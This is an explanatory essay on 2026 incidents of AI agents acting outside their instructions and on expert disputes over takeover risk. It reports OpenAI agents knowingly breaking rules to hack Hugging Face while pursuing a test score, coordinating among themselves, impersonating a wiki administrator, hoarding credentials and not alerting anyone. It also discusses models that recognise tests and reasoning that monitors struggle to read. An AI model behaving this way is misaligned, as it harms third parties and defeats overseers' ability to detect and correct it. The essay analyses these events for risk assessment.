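In the cases with good records, no agent abandoned its job to pursue plans of its own, which is what the word "rogue" suggests. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had any goal beyond its assigned exercise, and the agents at Hugging Face were trying to score better on the test OpenAI had given them. Those agents weren't a rogue deployment in the usual sense either, because OpenAI had started them itself, although it didn't know what they were doing.

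*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* instead calls the break-in an "accidental cyberattack", which is accurate about OpenAI's intentions but misleading about the agents, which took this harmful action autonomously in pursuit of an ordinary goal. They planned the intrusion over several days, and many of them noted that it was out of bounds.

Some people suspect the dramatic language served OpenAI. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the company's disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second." A developer does stand to gain from appearing to own an alarmingly capable model. But Hugging Face had reported the intrusion before OpenAI said anything, and outside investigators later found that many more agents were involved than first believed. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready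 to acknowledge what the attack implied. Its author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

### The incidents and the five claims of the film

The first of the five claims drawn from *The Terminator* is that the system acts against its instructions. The Hugging Face case supports this claim best, because the agents had clear rules about how to solve their tasks and knowingly broke them. Anthropic's and AISI's agents had no explicit rule about which systems to leave alone, so they were more reckless than disobedient. None of the reports describes an agent resisting shutdown.

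The second claim concerns the power to do great damage. The agents were impressive, but fell far short of what the film shows. They broke into a well-known technology company in a few days, working faster and in larger numbers than most human attackers could. But nobody died, and the known damage (stolen data, deleted records and a lot of repair work) is far below Shevlane and colleagues' threshold for extreme harm.

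Evidence for the third claim, that the system can keep itself running, is weak. Anthropic states that Claude never tried to copy itself out of its test environment. At Hugging Face, the agents depended on OpenAI's computers throughout, and the attack faded when many of their runs ended. Some agents sacrificed their own runs to gather information for the others, nearly the opposite of Skynet's behaviour. Hinton's argument about subgoals has some support, however. OpenAI saw agents start to collect access and credentials because these might be generally useful, though nobody had told them to.

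No agent controlled physical force, so the incidents offer nothing in support of the fourth claim.

The fifth claim is that people can't stop the system. Staff could stop the agents by ending their runs once they knew what was happening, but noticing was harder. AISI took three days to notice, OpenAI took 11 days from the start of the July attack, and Anthropic took months. On 23 July two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the Hugging Face break-in as an example of AI escaping human control. OpenAI could already switch its agents off that month, but for most of the attack nobody at the company knew there was a reason to do so.

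## How experts read the evidence

People who have followed the same tests and incidents disagree widely about how much danger lies ahead. Some researchers put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, while others think an AI takeover is too speculative to guide policy. They disagree less about the present danger. Even Nate Soares, who is among the most alarmed and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said after the July break-in that AI agents weren't yet seizing energy, computing power or human helpers, according to The Star's *When AI goes rogue*.

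### Why some researchers are alarmed

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that AI agents acting as a swarm could become capable of seizing control of the internet within six to 12 months unless companies do more work on safeguards, Veiga reports. That would be between mid-March and mid-September 2027. Amodei was describing what the agents might be able to do and did not predict that they would do it.

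A few days earlier, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He also thought the company was "trying its best", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, gave a similar estimate but accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

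Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had started several others. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, explains that separate agents had instead found each other and formed teams. She calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was most disturbed by how the agents communicated and by their selflessness. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, wrote that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot".

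In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) explained to a Senate subcommittee why later failures might come without warning. He is a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs a small non-profit, the AI Futures Project. He starts from the companies' plan to automate AI research. AI already writes almost all their code, and he guesses there is about a 50% chance that they automate the whole process by the end of 2028. The companies would then run AI swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. People would supervise these swarms much as a board of directors supervises a company, relying on explanations written by the AIs.

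Kokotajlo fears that people might not notice if those AIs pursued the wrong goals. Models increasingly recognise tests, so good test results will soon reveal little about how they behave outside tests. The models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative, and better hacking skills could help them hide evidence. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, supported the point about reasoning at the same hearing. When a senator asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people can't clearly interpret, he replied "Minus 12 months," meaning that they had started doing so a year earlier (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

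The July attack supports only part of this argument. OpenAI's agents broke rules they understood, but their written reasoning was still clear enough that the company's monitoring software would have raised an alarm if it had been switched on.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, gives the most alarming short-term estimate. He puts the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10% and wants AI companies to stop their work on algorithms "right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

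### Why others are not

Narayanan and Kapoor are calm about AI mainly because they think a technology changes the world only as fast as people adopt it. Their 2025 essay compares AI with electricity, which factories took decades to use well. They expect hospitals, courts and power companies to hand important decisions to AI slowly and to learn from small failures along the way. They also argue that intelligence is different from power, because any system, however intelligent, can affect only what it can reach, and people can limit its permissions, monitor it and build in ways to stop it.

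This argument is strong for hospitals but weaker for dangers that start inside AI companies, which adopt their own agents immediately and give them code, computing power and broad permissions. The attack on Hugging Face began inside such a company. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI had neglected ordinary precautions that would have stopped the attack.

Other sceptics doubt that an AI could keep power if it seized some. It would need electricity, replacement chips and people or robots to do repairs, while its opponents tried to cut it off. METR's finding that agents in early 2026 couldn't make a rogue deployment robust fits this view, though the finding may not hold for later models. Vermeer's team at RAND couldn't rule out human extinction but concluded that it would be extremely hard to cause. A disease that killed 99.99% of people, for example, would still leave about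 800,000 alive. However, an AI could take over without killing most people.

Some sceptics think people are a greater danger than AI itself. The journalist Franzen makes this argument in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (September 2026). He expects any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity to be intelligent enough to value it, and says that if one did attack, people could fight back with other AIs of similar power. He worries much more about people sending AI on destructive missions.

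The claim that intelligence brings respect for humanity has little support. LeCun and Zador, who are also optimists, argued that intelligence can serve any goal, which implies it could serve a bad one. Franzen's point about friendly AIs is stronger, but it assumes those AIs would stay on our side. At Hugging Face, most of the agents active at the height of the attack joined in, and none alerted a person.

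Much more evidence supports his concern about misuse, since people have already used AI in many real attacks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* similarly treats the missing filters as a more serious disclosure than Anthropic's higher estimate of the risk from misalignment. But a large risk from misuse doesn't reduce the risk from autonomous agents.

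### Who changed their minds

Several people became more worried during the second half of 2026. In May, the New York Times journalist who interviewed Soares thought it was premature at best to write about AI as an existential threat, but decided to do so after the July incidents. In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel began to expect superintelligence, AI that outthinks people at everything, by 2030. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Patel's change among several such revisions, but also has a section on the many sceptics who remain.

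That list isn't a fair sample. Mowshowitz is himself alarmed, and people who keep the same opinion rarely announce it. Some critics accept that the incidents were serious but object to how others describe them. Moody (2026) calls "going rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, but finds it worrying that OpenAI agents impersonated the administrator of a German-language wiki they were using to collaborate.

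The researcher Ege Erdil debated Kokotajlo in November. They differed most on whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) puts Erdil's estimate at around 20% and Kokotajlo's above 50%. Both thought even the lower figure was high enough to require a serious plan. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so someone can expect much slower progress than Kokotajlo does and still think the next few years are risky.

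### What METR thought of Anthropic's own assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the company's models up to 15 July. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in February. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, undetected misalignment affecting all its behaviour. If a model did, the company claims only that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so the low rating depends heavily on such misalignment being rare. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence that such misalignment is rare.

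In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight because they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR questioned the company's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

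METR had far more access when it examined the risk from automating AI research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The main disagreement was over how Anthropic described its speed-up from AI. The public version of the August report said AI had sped the company up significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two"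 would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a speed-up of 1.3.

A separate METR study estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The team spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. The estimate also mainly covers well-defined tasks, which the opening of AP's (2026) story doesn't mention.

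Outsiders can't fully check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's finding of low risk applies to models from July, so it doesn't contradict Christiano's estimate for the following year.

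### Surveys and forecasting panels

Surveys are a better guide to what experts as a group think than individual warnings, which attract attention partly because they are extreme. However, the best-known surveys predate the events of 2026.

In autumn 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those they contacted. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields. Participants debated one another for months and competed for prizes based partly on accuracy.

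| Who and when | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome, because people can't control advanced AI | 10% (median) |
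| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | more than 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover next year | about 10% |

The two medians from 2023 can't both be right. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Grace and colleagues asked different people each version of the question, and the narrower one apparently made the danger easier to imagine. Since a change of wording can double the median, the difference between 5% and 10% doesn't mean much, but the difference between 0.38% and 10% is harder to dismiss.

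### Why these numbers are hard to check

People can check a weather forecaster by seeing whether it rained on about a tenth of the days given a 10% chance of rain. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction this way, because extinction can happen only once and would leave no one to compare the forecasts with the outcome.

Even a prediction for a single year is a weak test. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a takeover next year at 10% and another at 0.1%, so they put the chance of no takeover at 90% and 99.9%. If none happens, someone who had trusted both equally should trust the second only slightly more, by about 53 to 47. A 2027 without a takeover would therefore barely count against Christiano.

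Forecasters can build a record on smaller questions. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had badly underestimated progress. But the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between accuracy on such questions and estimates of extinction risk, so the record doesn't show whose estimate of that risk is better.

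METR's November findings also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) These errors were all in the same direction, which is a reason to take forecasts of rapid progress seriously. It is a much weaker reason to believe forecasts of catastrophe, which also depend on how AI behaves and how people respond.

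Jobs and funding may influence experts on both sides. Amodei sells the technology he warns about, so his warnings could advertise its power, though they also invite regulation. Kokotajlo's organisation and METR exist to study dangers from AI and would matter less if those dangers seemed small. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Narayanan and Kapoor write a newsletter named after their view that AI is normal technology, so changing their minds would be awkward.

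Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. These ties are a good reason to want other evaluators as well, but they don't make METR's criticism of Anthropic less credible, since friendship would more likely have softened it.

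Selection may matter even more than money. People who think AI could end humanity are more likely to go into safety research, and people who find the idea absurd seldom spend years studying it, so a high average risk estimate among safety researchers partly reflects who chose the job. The news also covers researchers who resign in protest but not colleagues who stay because the risks seem manageable to them.

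### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about facts we will learn in time. The Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't spend eight weeks trying to identify those facts. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20% and the sceptics' was about 0.1%, and neither estimate changed much. One of their best test questions was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Experiments by Air and colleagues have since shown that AI can copy itself onto easy targets, but not that it can avoid shutdown.

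The pace of improvement should become clearer soonest. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In his November debate, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, earlier than his Senate testimony suggested. Erdil expected AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. By the end of 2027, at least one of them should look clearly wrong.

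It is less clear how well defenders will do. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a firm that protects industrial systems, told the Senate hearing about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker towards the network that runs the equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Sceptics can point out that a simple precaution worked. But Gaudette warned that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks, and agents spreading across the internet could start with the weakest targets.

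Experts also disagree about whether training can keep up. Erdil and Kokotajlo debated how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice. Kokotajlo thinks the science of aligning AI agents is more like psychology than engineering, and fears that companies will mistake a temporary fix for a solution. He notes that the agents behind the July attack had apparently received some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests. But Anthropic's training on ethical advice reduced harmful behaviour in situations quite different from the training, which a temporary fix shouldn't do. The best evidence would come from situations that developers hadn't anticipated, and so far that evidence is mixed. GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor in everyday programming but worse in AISI's simulated hacking test.
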